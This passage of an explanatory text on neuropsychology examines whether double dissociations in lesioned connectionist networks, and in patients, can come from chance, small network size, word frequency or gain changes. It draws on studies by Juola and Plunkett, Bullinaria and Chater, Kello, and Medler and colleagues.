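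The evidence is stronger for regular nouns and regular verbs. The network was tested on 2,254 regular nouns and 824 regular verbs, so a large gap between the two scores cannot come from a few words, and some lesions really did harm one class more than the other. The reason may be that the two input units that specify the ending have only 400 connections to the hidden layer. About 600 words in the training list occur both as nouns and as verbs, and for these words only those two units indicate which ending is needed. A lesion that happened to remove the most important of the 400 connections could impair verbs in general. If this is the reason, the network does contain a small part that matters more to one task, although that part would not count as a verb module.

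Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *The Rise and Fall of English Inflectional Morphology*, lesioned five such networks 360 times at 18 levels of severity. On average, regular words survived better than irregular ones, and nouns better than verbs. They then sorted the same words into meaningless classes, by whether the first sound came from the first or second half of the alphabet and by whether the computer's code for that sound was odd or even. Odd and even words did not differ significantly, but words from the first half of the alphabet survived significantly better than words from the second, probably because common words resist damage and were unevenly distributed between the halves. When Juola and Plunkett allowed for how common each word was, the difference between nouns and verbs also disappeared, while the difference between regular and irregular words remained. A reliable difference in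 how well two classes survive damage therefore does not prove that the network treats them as classes.

### How many lopsided lesions to expect

Juola and Plunkett do not report how strongly the scores were correlated or how many lesions counted as dissociations. An invented example shows what chance can do. Suppose that scores on two tasks both average 70 per cent after a lesion, that each has a standard deviation of 10 points, and that the correlation r between them is 0.5. The standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread around their average, and for the difference between the two scores it is

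√(10² + 10² − 2 · r · 10 · 10) = √100 = 10 points

In a bell curve, about 2.3 per cent of cases lie more than two standard deviations above the average, and the same share lie more than two below it. So about 24 of the 1,065 lesions should favour task 1 by more than 20 points, and about another 24 should favour task 2 by more than 20. These numbers depend heavily on the correlation.

| Correlation between the tasks | Standard deviation of the difference | Lesions favouring each task by over 20 points |
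|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.1 | 84 |
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 24 |
| 0.73 | 7.3 | 3 or 4 |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 0 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the most lopsided lesion in each direction should have a gap of about 32 points between its scores on the two tasks. Someone who published only those two cases would report scores of roughly 86 and 54 per cent for one lesion, and 54 and 86 per cent for the other. Readers would see a striking double dissociation and would not know about the other 1,063 lesions, most of which affected both tasks to a similar degree.

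The safeguards against resource artefacts do not help here. The 24 lesions on each side make 576 possible pairs, and at least nine in ten would be crossovers. With the undamaged network as a third point, these crossovers would also be reversed associations. Both criteria rule out explanations in which a single quantity varies, but random lesions vary in thousands of ways, since each one removes a different set of connections.

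Juola and Plunkett compare this selection to what a neurologist sees in an emergency ward, where most people with head injuries have no interesting combination of symptoms. The patients described in journals are rare examples of what a head injury can do, and may reveal little about what it usually does. A modeller can lesion the same network enough times to learn the average effects, so Juola and Plunkett suggest that networks may be better evidence than patients about how mental processes break down.

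### Short tests

The undamaged network got only 20 of the 26 irregular nouns right. Juola and Plunkett scored damaged copies against that baseline, so each irregular noun is worth five points, and a gap of 20 points may amount to four words.

Suppose a lesion leaves the network with a 70 per cent chance of getting any given word right. On a test of n words, the standard deviation of the score due to luck alone is

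√(0.7 · 0.3 / n)

This is about 10 points for a test of 20 words and 1.6 points for a test of all 824 regular verbs. A 20-word test can therefore produce all the scatter assumed in the example above, even if every lesion does the same underlying harm. Words that share connections tend to fail together, so the real figures will differ, but a short test will still give a noisier score than a long one.

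A 2006 follow-up from Oxford, published in Brain and Language, confirmed that chance double dissociations are much more likely when the researcher tests only a few items. It again used a network with a single route and only one kind of information, and systematically measured how damage affected different classes of inflected words. Double dissociations between regular and irregular words did occur by chance, but the model predicts that they should be extremely rare. The paper adds that neuropsychologists seldom report how scores are distributed among patients with a disorder, so chance may explain more published cases than they suppose.

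Chance should produce these dissociations only rarely, which also limits how many it can explain. When researchers screened people with Broca's aphasia for FCL's advantage with irregular verbs, they found it in one in five. That is not extremely rare, so either short tests inflated the number or something besides chance contributed, such as the difficulty of pronouncing words like "liked".

### Counting dissociations among patients

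With large groups of patients, researchers can check how often lopsided scores occur. Bates and colleagues examined patients at a clinic in Rome, some at risk of aphasia and others at risk of neglect, a failure to attend to one side of space or of one's own body. They counted a patient as strongly dissociated if one score was at least one standard deviation above the group's average and the other at least one below it.

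| Pair of tests | Patients | Correlation | Expected if unrelated | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects and naming actions | 157 | 0.84 | 9 | 0 |
| Two tests of neglect of space | 146 | 0.60 | 9 | 2 |
| Repeating and understanding sentences | 130 | 0.35 | 8 | 3 |
| Neglect of space and neglect of the body | 145 | 0.21 | 9 | 6 |

As the correlation falls, dissociations become more common, as in the invented example. But most of these groups contained no double dissociation by this strict standard. Only the comparison between repeating sentences and understanding them produced cases in both directions, with two patients in one direction and one in the other. Not every clinic can therefore expect to find two opposite and extreme cases among 150 patients.

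Extreme cases can be hard to interpret, as in a smaller group of 30 stroke patients whose data Roelofs (2024) reanalysed in *Wernicke's functional neuroanatomy model of language turns 150*. All had damage to the left arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that links language areas at the side and front of the brain. Their scores for naming pictures and repeating words correlated at 0.73. Yet one patient named 95 per cent of the pictures and repeated only 60 per cent of the words, while another named 28 per cent of the pictures and repeated every word.

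Roelofs argues that damage to a single tract serving both tasks should produce the correlation but not the double dissociation. He proposes that the bundle contains two tracts, one for repetition and one for naming, and that damage usually affects both because they lie close together. In his computer model, damage confined to the repetition tract gives scores of 100 per cent for naming and 57 per cent for repetition. Damage confined to the naming tract gives 34 per cent for naming and 100 per cent for repetition. Both results are close to the patients' scores, but the scans did not distinguish the two tracts, so Roelofs had to assume which one was damaged in each patient.

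Juola and Plunkett's network is a counterexample to the first step of this argument, because it produced both correlated scores and opposite dissociations without separate tracts. Whether chance could plausibly explain these two patients depends on how unusual they are. Suppose the two tasks have equal average scores, each with a standard deviation of 30 points. With a correlation of 0.73, the difference between a patient's two scores has a standard deviation of 22 points. A gap like the first patient's 35 points should occur in one or two patients out of 30, and a gap like the second patient's 72 points in only about one in 2,000. These figures are rough, since percentages cannot follow a bell curve exactly and repetition may be the easier task. The first patient therefore seems to need no special explanation, but the second probably does. That explanation could be something other than Roelofs's,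 because a stroke can also damage areas outside the tract that are needed for recognising pictures.

### What chance cannot imitate

One response to the problem is to set a statistical standard for calling a single patient's scores a dissociation. In *Wanted*, Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray argued that researchers had thought carefully about what follows from a dissociation but had neglected how to decide whether one is present. They proposed definitions of deficits, single dissociations and double dissociations based on statistical tests.

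A classical dissociation is conventionally defined as one impaired score and one normal score. Crawford and Garthwaite added the requirement that the gap between the two scores be unusual compared with the gaps found in healthy people. *Evaluation of Criteria for Classical Dissociations in Single-Case Studies* (Crawford and Garthwaite, 2005) tested both definitions on large numbers of simulated people. The conventional definition often found dissociations in people with no injury, and very often found them in patients whose two deficits were equal. With the added requirement, the error rate was low for healthy people and acceptable for patients with equal deficits. *Detecting dissociations in single-case studies*, also by Crawford and Garthwaite, used a further simulation to examine strong dissociations, in which performance on both tasks may be impaired but one is impaired much more. Both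 methods it examined rarely misclassified healthy people.

These tests protect against mistaking ordinary variation among healthy people for an effect of injury. Juola and Plunkett's lesions pose a different problem, because the injuries and many of their unequal effects were real. Undamaged copies of one network all have identical scores, so even a small gap in a damaged copy is abnormal by comparison. Each damaged copy should instead be compared with other equally damaged copies. Even then, a test that treats the most unusual 5 per cent as significant will pick out about 53 of 1,065 lesions, and a researcher who publishes only those will seem to have found many dissociations.

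Retesting with new words removes the luck that comes from short tests. If a patient scored 86 and 54 per cent because of which 20 words were on each list, the gap should shrink on new lists. The words have to be new because a lesioned network that gives the same answer to the same input every time would repeat its score. Bates and colleagues warn that unreliable tests lower the correlation between two measures and so create false dissociations. But retesting cannot remove luck in where the damage fell, because a lesion that happened to hit connections important for verbs will impair verbs on every test.

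Finding more patients with the same pattern adds only limited support. In the invented example, someone who had found one lesion with a gap of over 20 points could keep searching and find 23 more in the same direction. Researchers therefore also need to report how many people they examined in these cases. Chance becomes a poor explanation if lopsided patients are much more common than expected from the correlation between the tasks, or if they form two distinct groups instead of the edges of one cloud of scores.

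A consistent relation between lesion site and deficit is the pattern least likely to arise by chance, provided that researchers choose the sites before they see the scores. Suppose they predict that damage at one site will impair task 1 more and damage at another will impair task 2 more, and then test ten new patients with each kind of damage. If each patient were equally likely to show either deficit, the probability that all 20 would fit the prediction would be one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The result would still be convincing if fewer patients fit, as long as the number was well above half. A match is weaker evidence if researchers search many sites after seeing the scores, because some site will fit by luck.

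Plaut's network would pass such a test on average, because lesions at its two sites tended to affect different kinds of word. Juola and Plunkett accept that such networks have functionally separate parts, but deny that the parts perform different types of computation, because every unit works in the same way. A consistent lesion site can therefore establish specialisation without showing that one site applies rules and another retrieves memories. Roelofs's proposal requires only specialisation. Researchers could test it by measuring the damage to each tract in new patients and predicting from the scans which task each patient will find harder.

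## What happens when the network is made larger

The lesioned networks described so far were all tiny compared with a brain, so some of their double dissociations may be small-scale artefacts, which appear only because a network has so few units that individual units matter greatly. In the 1990s John Bullinaria and Nick Chater lesioned networks of different sizes and concluded that double dissociations disappear in the larger ones. Their work is the main evidence against the claim that a network without modules can produce them.

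### Opposite deficits from single units

Wood (1978) ran some of the earliest lesion experiments on an artificial network, as variations on Lashley's work with rats, and Sartori published similar experiments in 1988. Both used very small networks that had learned to associate pairs of patterns, and both found lesions that seemed to dissociate some associations from others.

Shallice did not count either study as an exception to his 1988 remark about properly distributed networks, for two reasons. First, he argued, remembering one pair of patterns and forgetting another is hardly a dissociation between two tasks. Second, individual units and connections are important to how networks this small work, which is unlikely to be true of a realistic network. Bullinaria later said that single neurons in these models had acted as "modules".

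Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied this question with a network of 8 input units, 16 hidden units and 8 output units that learned a rule and a less common sub-rule. The rule was to copy a string of eight binary digits. The sub-rule applied when the first four digits were all ones or all zeros, and required the network to flip each of the last three digits while copying the rest. For example, the network had to copy 01101010 unchanged but turn 11111010 into 11111101. Of the 256 possible strings, 224 followed the rule and 32 the sub-rule, and the network saw each sub-rule string twice as often as each rule string.

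The table gives the strongest dissociations that they found in a typical network.

| Damage | Errors on rule strings | Errors on sub-rule strings |
|---|---|---|
| All weights multiplied by the same factor | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| Each weight multiplied by a random factor | 37.1% | 100.0% |
| Random noise added to the weights | 21.4% | 84.4% |
| One hidden unit removed | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| A different hidden unit removed | 50.0% | 25.0% |
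| One input connection removed | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| A different input connection removed | 41.5% | 0.0% |

Damage spread over all the weights affected the sub-rule far more than the rule. Removing a single unit or connection could affect either one more than the other. One input connection was essential for half of the sub-rule strings but only one of the 224 rule strings. Another was essential for two-fifths of the rule strings and none of the sub-rule strings. Together, these two lesions produce a large crossover double dissociation. A network trained with a different algorithm gave similar results.

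Bullinaria and Chater considered the double dissociations quite weak, especially where lesions impaired the rule, because chance could more easily have produced those cases. They also found that the usual statistical test overstates the significance of such differences. When they gave networks random weights, so that the expected error rate was 50 per cent for both kinds of string, differences expected by chance in 1 per cent of cases occurred in 8 per cent. Differences expected once in 10,000 networks occurred 85 times. The test assumes that errors on different strings are independent, but the strings share all their weights. Sub-rule strings also begin with the same four digits, so an untrained network probably treats many of them alike and gets them right or wrong together. When Bullinaria and Chater defined the two classes in another way, dissociations were much rarer than the test predicted.

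Bullinaria and Chater's other reservation was about the network's size. It had twice as many hidden units as it needed, yet it still contained a few units and connections whose removal alone produced a dissociation, so it was not fully distributed by Shallice's standard. They thought that these crucial units performed no identifiable function on their own, and certainly not the function that someone would infer from the double dissociation. The lesions that spoiled exactly half of the sub-rule strings do suggest that a unit might detect either the four ones or the four zeros. That unit would still be a detector for one pattern of digits, not a component for the sub-rule.

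A longer paper in 1995 compared small networks with larger ones, using the same 224 regular and 32 less regular strings, and also a set with 16 items whose outputs were random. The networks were damaged by removing random hidden units, removing random connections, multiplying all the weights by the same factor, or adding noise to the weights, and all four methods gave very similar results. In small networks, some lesions impaired the regular items more and others impaired the exceptions more. As hidden units were added and processing became more distributed, no lesions impaired the regular items more, which left a single dissociation in which the exceptions always failed first.

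### How much depends on one unit

Bullinaria later proposed a way to tell whether a network is large enough. The contribution ratio compares the input that one hidden unit sends to an output unit with that output unit's total input:

C = cᵢⱼ / Σₖ cᵢₖ

Here cᵢⱼ is the contribution of hidden unit j to output unit i, and the denominator sums over all the hidden units. Bullinaria counts an output that should be 1 as correct if it is above 0.9, which requires a total above 2.2. An output that should be 0 needs a total below −2.2.

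Suppose four hidden units contribute 6, −3, 2 and −1. The total is 4, which gives an output of 0.98. The largest contribution is 1.5 times the total. Removing that unit leaves a total of −2 and an output of 0.12, which is badly wrong. Removing the unit that contributes −3 raises the total to 7 and makes the answer more secure. Two lesions of the same size therefore have opposite effects on the same item. If this happens across many items, some lesions will impair mostly one class and some mostly another.

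Now suppose a hundred hidden units contribute an average of 0.04 each. The total is again 4, but a typical ratio is only 0.01. Removing ten typical units leaves 3.6, well above 2.2, and 46 would have to be removed before the output was wrong. It also makes little difference which ten units the lesion removes.

A large number of units does not guarantee this, because large contributions can cancel each other out. If fifty units each contribute 1.04 and the other fifty each contribute −0.96, the total is still 4 and the average is still 0.04. But removing ten units at random now has a 37 per cent chance of bringing the total below 2.2. For a network to be distributed in the relevant sense, each unit's contribution has to be small compared with the total.

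Bullinaria plotted 10,000 contribution ratios from each of two networks that had learned the same mixture of regular and irregular items. Many contributions were much larger than their totals in the network with 30 hidden units, but very few were larger in the network with 100. He concluded that avoiding small-scale artefacts takes tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units for the task. His and Chater's 1993 network had only twice the minimum.

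Whether a network is large therefore depends on how much it has to learn. Juola and Plunkett's network had 200 hidden units, more than many of Bullinaria's, but it had to inflect more than 3,000 words. Random lesions still produced opposite deficits in it, possibly because it was too small for its task.

Opposite lesions also do not disappear at any particular network size. Suppose each hidden unit's contribution shrinks in proportion as a modeller adds units, and every lesion removes the same share of units. The random variation in the remaining total then falls with the square root of the number of units, so halving it takes four times as many units. Lesions with unusual effects become rarer as the network grows, but a modeller who makes enough lesions may still find some.

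Bullinaria suggests a shortcut for modellers who cannot use a large network. In a large distributed network, a lesion that leaves 80 per cent of the hidden units also leaves about 80 per cent of each output unit's total input. Multiplying all the weights in a smaller network by 0.8 has roughly the same effect, without the random fluctuations that a real lesion would cause there. This is a sensible way to estimate the average effect of damage in a large network, but it cannot show how often lesions depart from that average, because it removes those fluctuations.

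### Why exceptions usually fail first

Large networks lose irregular items before regular ones because of how they learn. Training on one regular item also improves the response to others, as "dint" did for "tint", while the weight changes that irregular items require tend to cancel out. Frequent items also get more changes in their favour than rare ones. Regular and frequent items therefore reach the correct response first, and their totals are furthest beyond the threshold by the end of training.

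Bullinaria showed this in a network with 10 input, 100 hidden and 10 output units. It learned two sets of 100 regular items, whose digits it had to copy in a fixed new order, and two sets of 10 irregular items with random outputs. One set of each kind appeared 20 times as often as the other. Regular items had larger totals than irregular ones of the same frequency, and frequent items had larger totals than rare ones of the same kind. When Bullinaria removed connections, the totals shrank towards zero and the items failed in roughly the reverse of the order the network had learned them.

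An invented example shows why damage then has a consistent direction. Suppose that a regular item has a total of 8 and an irregular one a total of 4, and that damage shrinks both by the same proportion. The irregular item fails when 55 per cent of its total is left, and the regular item fails when 27.5 per cent is left. Between these two points the network gets only the regular item right, and at no level of damage does it get only the irregular item right.

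Noise makes the totals vary at random instead of shrinking them, but the items that start closest to the threshold are still the most likely to cross it first. The same explanation covers the mistakes of surface dyslexics like KT. When the total for an irregularly pronounced letter falls below its threshold, the nearest alternative is usually the regular pronunciation.

Network size also affects the outcome when a patient or network relearns after damage. In 1993, Bullinaria and Chater found that retraining a minimal network could create, destroy or reverse a dissociation. In networks with spare units, retraining repaired the damage completely and no dissociation remained. Bullinaria expects incomplete retraining to widen the usual gap, since regular items are quicker to relearn as well as to learn.

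This explanation of the result does not depend on the particular networks Bullinaria and Chater trained. In a large enough distributed network, the differences between individual units average out, so random lesions of one kind differ only in how much they remove. All items then depend on a single resource, the share of the network that remains, which rules out a crossover.

This leaves two ways to find an exception to Bullinaria and Chater's claim, and later work tried both. A modeller can look for two classes of item whose scores cross as damage increases, or for two kinds of damage that do not amount to losing the same resource.

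### When the exceptions are common words

Virginia Marchman reported the opposite result in 1993. She trained a network with 45 input, 45 hidden and 60 output units to produce English past tenses. According to Bullinaria, she concluded that regular verbs became increasingly vulnerable to damage, while irregular verbs were "relatively impervious" to it.

This happened because Marchman presented irregular verbs up to 15 times as often as regular ones. Frequent items have the same advantage in training as regular ones, so an irregular item repeated often enough can resist damage better than a regular one. Bullinaria found the same reversal in his own network, where irregular items that appeared 20 times as often as regular ones were learned faster and resisted damage better. He therefore objected to calling Marchman's finding an effect of regularity, because the effect of frequency had outweighed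 that of regularity.

This analysis of the network is right, but it does not make Marchman's choice unreasonable, because irregular verbs are more common in English. Hare and Elman showed in 1995 how this can happen as a language changes. Speakers tend to regularise or abandon irregular words that they don't use often. People who learn English therefore always learn regularity and frequency together.

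It is much less clear how strongly frequency should count in a model. Seidenberg and McClelland compressed word frequencies logarithmically in their reading network. A word that occurs 1,000 times is 100 times as frequent as one that occurs 10 times, but after compression it counts only about three times as much. Later reading models did better with the actual frequencies. Bullinaria warns that a poor choice can easily reverse the dissociation, and suggests checking the choice independently against reaction times and the ages at which children learn words.

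Marchman's network still showed a single dissociation, but in the opposite direction. In *The Role of Frequency in Modeling Double Dissociations*, Gonnerman, Harm and Andersen repeated Bullinaria and Chater's 1995 simulations with frequencies taken from the English past tense. They used networks of 100 and 600 hidden units and removed either hidden units or connections. In networks of both sizes, some lesions impaired rule-governed items more, and others impaired sub-rules or exceptions more. Lesions that spared sub-rules or exceptions were relatively rare in the large networks, which Gonnerman and colleagues compared to the rarity of patients with this pattern.

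This is the most direct challenge to the claim that double dissociations disappear with size, because the network had 600 hidden units and the frequencies came from a real language. But the report is one page long and omits the scores, how rare the unusual lesions were, how large the gaps were and whether any pair of lesions formed a crossover. The result is still plausible. If frequency brings the totals for exceptions close to those for rules, even the small random variation left in a large network can determine which class fails first. In Bullinaria and Chater's networks, the classes were further apart, so the variation would have had to be much greater to have this effect.

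### A crossover in a distributed network

Bullinaria's own later simulations produced a stronger exception. He again used networks with 10 input, 100 hidden and 10 output units, but trained them on 200 regular and 20 irregular items. He varied how much more often the irregular items appeared, over five orders of magnitude, and damaged the trained networks by removing either hidden units or connections. For each network, he recorded the largest gap in each direction between the scores on regular and irregular items as damage reduced both from 100 per cent to zero.

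He could get any dissociation he wanted by choosing the ratio of irregular to regular item frequency. When irregular items were not much more frequent than regular ones, damage mainly impaired the irregular items, and when they were extremely frequent, it mainly impaired the regular ones. Near a ratio of 30, the same network showed large dissociations in both directions, losing mostly regular items with mild damage and mostly irregular items with severe damage.

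So far the result is only two crossing curves, as in the accounts of Alzheimer's disease by Devlin and colleagues. Bullinaria, in *Dissociation in Connectionist Systems*, accepts that such a pattern is a resource artefact and sees no conflict with the conventional inference, which already excludes such patterns.

The crossover appears in a comparison of the two kinds of damage, removing hidden units and removing connections. Both lowered the scores on regular and irregular items, but at different rates. As an invented example, suppose mild damage of one kind leaves the network with 60 per cent of regular items and 90 per cent of irregular items correct, while more severe damage of the other kind leaves it with 65 and 40 per cent. The second network is better at regular items and the first at irregular ones. At a frequency ratio of about 30, Bullinaria found degrees of damage that gave this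 kind of crossover between frequent irregular items and infrequent regular ones.

He had therefore found an exception to the conclusion he had reached with Chater. He explained that their 1995 simulations had not allowed frequency and regularity to compete. His network had no component for either kind of item, and it had enough hidden units that very few contributions exceeded the totals they were part of. The crossover did not depend on one or two crucial units.

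The result requires frequency and regularity to be closely balanced, and the two damaged networks to have suffered different kinds of damage, each in the right amount. Bullinaria asks whether this is "rather unnatural", and answers that the history of languages can produce a balance between frequency and regularity. That is a reason to expect the two to have opposing effects in real vocabularies, but not to expect those effects to be almost equal. However, a vocabulary contains words of many frequencies, so some selections of words may come close.

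Researchers testing patients can choose regular and irregular words of equal frequency. This should remove the balance on which the crossover depends, so that damage mainly impairs the irregular words. The matching is imperfect because, as Shallice pointed out, nobody knows how often a given patient met each word while learning it. But an error large enough to mimic a ratio of 30 seems unlikely.

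The need for two kinds of damage is a less serious limitation, since patients do suffer different kinds of injury. It is more of a problem for modellers. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020) surveyed the literature and found that modellers had often assumed that different ways of damaging a network were equivalent, although some had used different kinds of damage to one model to explain different disorders. Guest and colleagues also compared the methods in two influential models and found that the effects depended on details of the training environment. Bullinaria's crossover is an example, because the difference between his two kinds of lesion could produce it only near one frequency ratio.

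### Turning one setting up or down

Christopher Kello reported another kind of exception in 2003. He obtained a double dissociation from a network by changing a single control parameter, without making two lesions at different places or of different kinds. In a fuller study with Daragh Sibley and David Plaut in 2005, the parameter was input gain, a number g that multiplies the total input to each unit in the layer between input and output:

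output = sigmoid( g · Σⱼ wⱼ · activityⱼ )

With low gain, units respond in much the same way to similar inputs, so the network follows the pattern that most similar items share. It can handle new items but makes mistakes on irregular ones, which resembles KT's surface dyslexia. With high gain, units magnify small differences between inputs, so the network can treat each familiar item separately, including the irregular ones. Its knowledge of familiar items then helps less with new ones, which resembles WB's phonological dyslexia.

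Adding units would not obviously remove this effect, because the gain changes for every unit in the layer at once and no unit matters more than another. The effect also reveals a gap in Bullinaria and Chater's tests. Multiplying the gain is the same as multiplying all the weights into that layer by the same factor. Bullinaria and Chater had suggested in 1993 that scaling all the weights might crudely represent an imbalance of neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells, but they found no evidence that it could produce a double dissociation. However, they compared rules and exceptions that the network had already learned, whereas Kello compared exceptions and new items, and both raised and lowered the gain.

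The logic is the same as in Ganis and Chater's network of loops and spirals, so a change in gain can give a crossover but not a reversed association. If WB really was worse than healthy readers at irregular words as well as non-words, a change in gain could not explain his scores without some further impairment. But Kello's network is less contrived than Ganis and Chater's, because it learned its mapping from examples and real patients differ on its two tasks.

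It is unclear whether an injury would raise the gain, since losing tissue removes inputs, which is more like lowering it. An injury might raise the gain indirectly by disturbing the chemicals that regulate how strongly neurons respond. If so, phonological dyslexia should sometimes improve with drugs that act on those chemicals, and it should not depend much on where the injury is. Without such evidence, the network shows that a single mechanism can fail in both ways, but not that this happened in the patients.

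### Why size can hide modules too

Bullinaria and Chater noticed that scattered damage to a large network would be very unlikely to reveal modules even if they existed, which limits what their own result can show. Suppose a large network has one module for long multiplication and one for long division, with 100 units each, and the two share another 200 units. If the modeller removes four of the 400 units at random, there is a 31 per cent chance that the multiplication module loses none. If the modeller removes 40, that chance falls to about one in 200,000. Each module will usually lose about ten of those 40 units, so both tasks will suffer to a similar degree.

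A modeller who scatters lesions through a large network and never finds a double dissociation has learned little about whether the network has modules, because one should expect that result whether or not it does. Bullinaria and Chater add that if someone did find a double dissociation, it would be hard to tell whether a distributed system had produced it or modules had formed during training.

In brains, unlike in these simulated networks, neurons with related functions often lie close together, and a stroke destroys neighbouring tissue rather than a random selection of cells. Such an injury can remove most of one group of neurons and leave another intact, however many neurons there are in each. Bullinaria and Chater gave this as a reason why artificial networks may be unreliable models of the effects of brain lesions. Similarly, Plaut's results are not a direct counterexample to their claim,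 because each of his lesions was confined to one set of connections. Adding units would reduce the variation between lesions at the same site, but it would not make his two sites alike.

Their claim therefore holds only in a narrower form. When random damage is spread through a large network with one hidden layer, and the two classes of item are equally frequent, the irregular items usually fail first, and opposite cases are artefacts of network size or rare accidents. Both the simulations and the reasoning about thresholds support this well. The more general claim, that a fully distributed network can produce only single dissociations, is false, because Bullinaria himself found a crossover in one. The evidence for the claim also comes mostly from rules and exceptions within one mapping, which are not much more like separate tasks than the associations Shallice had objected to in Wood's and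 Sartori's work.

For interpreting patients, how often such a network would show a double dissociation matters more than whether it ever could. On Davies's account, a double dissociation favours separate routes to the extent that a single route would be unlikely to produce one. Bullinaria and Chater's results make one unlikely after scattered damage to a large network, and the known exceptions raise the probability only under special conditions. Bullinaria's exception requires the closest balancing. Gonnerman and colleagues' exception has the most natural conditions, but without numbers nobody can say how much it raises the probability. Kello's exception requires a disturbance that nobody has shown in the relevant patients.

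A large crossover between two stroke patients is therefore unlikely to be due to chance differences in which neurons each injury hit. More likely, the injuries fell on parts of the brain that matter to different degrees for the two tasks, as in Plaut's network. Chater did not regard the work on size as a defence of the traditional inference. By 2003 he was applying the same doubts to brain scans, where two tasks that use all the same machinery can still produce different "hot spots" of activity if each uses some parts more than the other does.

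## Lesion results compared with a structure that is known

A modeller can work out what each part of an intact network does, then lesion the network and check whether someone who knew only the scores would have described it correctly. A neuropsychologist who infers two components from KT and WB can't check this way, because they can't look inside either reader. Plaut and Shallice did a little of this checking when they measured the activity of their clean-up units. Later researchers made the comparison more systematically, some in networks with built-in parts and others in networks without them.

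### Reading the units before removing them

In *Functional localization and double dissociations*, Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005) asked whether a lesioned network's deficits match what the lost units had learned to do. They distinguished this question from Farah's locality assumption, which concerns whether damage to one part disturbs the others.

They took their first task from Bullinaria and Chater. It has a rule for copying eight binary digits and a sub-rule for strings that begin with four identical digits. Their network also had 16 hidden units, like Bullinaria and Chater's, but it used a less common kind called value units. A value unit's activity follows a bell curve, highest when its total input is close to a particular value and lower on either side.

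To find out what a unit did, Medler and colleagues presented the strings to the intact network and recorded the unit's activity, much as a physiologist records from a single nerve cell. They grouped the strings that produced similar activity and looked for what each group had in common. For example, a unit that is active for strings with a one in third place and inactive for the rest encodes the third digit. They also calculated the variance of each unit's activity. A unit with low variance responds in much the same way to every string, so it can do little to tell them apart.

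Each lesion removed one hidden unit by holding its activity at zero, though another constant might have had a different effect. Every hidden unit in 20 trained networks was lesioned in turn. Double dissociations were easy to find. Of the 16 lesions to each network, an average of 4.75 impaired the sub-rule more and 3.9 impaired the rule more. Another 4.75 impaired the two by amounts within 10 percentage points of each other, and the rest caused no errors.

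Medler and colleagues list the function and the lesion result of every unit in one network. The table gives the percentage of errors on sub-rule strings minus the percentage on rule strings, so a negative number means the lesion impaired performance on rule strings more.

| What the intact unit encoded | Number of units | Difference after removal |
|---|---|---|
| A single digit of the input | 10 | −25 to −43 for nine units, 0 for one |
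| Strings that follow the sub-rule | 3 | +31, +44 and +50 |
| Nothing interpretable | 3 | 0, 0 and −4 |

Assuming that units encoding single digits should matter more to the rule, the lesion results match the internal analysis for 15 of the 16 units. The exception encoded a single digit, but removing it did not affect one kind of string more than the other. Since ten units encoded single digits and there are only eight digits, another unit may have encoded the same digit and compensated for the loss. Removing units with higher variance also caused more errors, and variance accounted for 78 per cent of the differences between units in the number of errors.

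Most of the crucial units in this network individually performed an identifiable function, whereas Bullinaria and Chater had thought that those in their small network did not. But the function often differed from the one the deficit suggests. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that nine units work on the rule, when each of them handles one digit, which the network also has to process under the sub-rule. A difference of −25 could mean 25 per cent errors on rule strings and none on sub-rule strings, or it could mean 50 and 25 per cent, in which case the unit matters to both.

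### A clean double dissociation with the wrong label

The second task was to classify logical arguments that used "If … then", "Or" or "Not both … and". The networks had 14 input, 9 hidden and 3 output units. Medler and colleagues reported one network with value units and one with the standard S-shaped units, and found a double dissociation in each. For each of the four units involved, the table shows what the unit detected when intact and how many errors the network made after it was removed.

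| Unit removed | "If … then" errors | "Or" errors | "Not both … and" errors | What the unit detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value network, unit 5 | 192 | 0 | 0 | "If … then" and "Not both … and" |
| Value network, unit 6 | 0 | 0 | 192 | "Not both … and" |
| Standard network, unit 2 | 150 | 167 | 0 | "If … then" and "Or" |
| Standard network, unit 8 | 163 | 0 | 144 | "If … then" and "Not both … and" |

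The first pair of lesions gives a clean double dissociation. Removing unit 5 ruins "If … then" arguments, removing unit 6 ruins "Not both … and" arguments, and neither lesion causes errors on the other kinds. But unit 5 also responded to "Not both … and", so a neuropsychologist who inferred a separate component for each kind of argument would be right about unit 6 and wrong about unit 5. Removing unit 5 caused no errors on "Not both … and", presumably because unit 6 was enough on its own. A lesion shows what the network cannot do without a unit, but the unit may also contribute to other tasks.

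In the second pair, the deficits match the functions of both units exactly, although the dissociation looks messier because both lesions also impair "If … then". The cleaner double dissociation was more misleading in this case, but two pairs are too few for a general rule.

The agreement may also be partly due to the value units. Variance accounted for 81 per cent of the differences in total errors in the value network but only 13 per cent in the standard network, a figure that can't be distinguished from zero with nine units.

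A double dissociation can occur in a model without functional localisation, meaning parts that specialise, although Medler and colleagues concluded that it cannot. Ganis and Chater's network of loops and spirals has no unit that matters more to one shape, and Kello produced opposite deficits by changing the gain of a whole layer. Medler and colleagues also removed single units from networks with only 9 or 16 hidden units, where one unit is most likely to be crucial. Their results do support the narrower claim that when losing one unit causes a specific deficit, the unit was probably doing something specific, but the deficit is an unreliable guide to what it was.

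### Separate parts that do not divide the work

The opposite test is to start with a network that has separate parts and check whether lesions would reveal them. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) built networks from two anatomical modules, each a group of densely connected neurons, and varied the number of connections between the modules.

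Each module received an image of a handwritten digit. The network had to name one of the two digits, and which one depended on whether both were odd, both were even, or one was odd and the other even. The task suits a division of labour because each module can recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

Béna and Goodman measured the separation of the modules with Q, a standard index that compares the share of connections inside groups with the share expected by chance. If p is the fraction of possible links between the modules that exist, then for these networks

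Q = ½ · (1 − p) / (1 + p)

Q is 0 when every neuron has a link to every other, and 0.5 when there are no links between the modules.

They measured specialisation in three ways:

- Probing: they froze the trained network and trained a new one to identify each digit from the activity of one module.
- Ablation: they trained a readout to identify the digits from both modules together, then silenced one module and recorded the loss.
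- Correlation: they held one digit fixed, varied the other, and checked how similar the module's activity remained.

Each method gives a score M for how strongly a module is tied to a digit. Béna and Goodman rescaled it so that the baseline b, which is 10 per cent for guessing among ten digits, counts as zero. They then took the difference between the two digits for each module, and combined the two modules:

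rescaled score = (M − b) / (1 − b)

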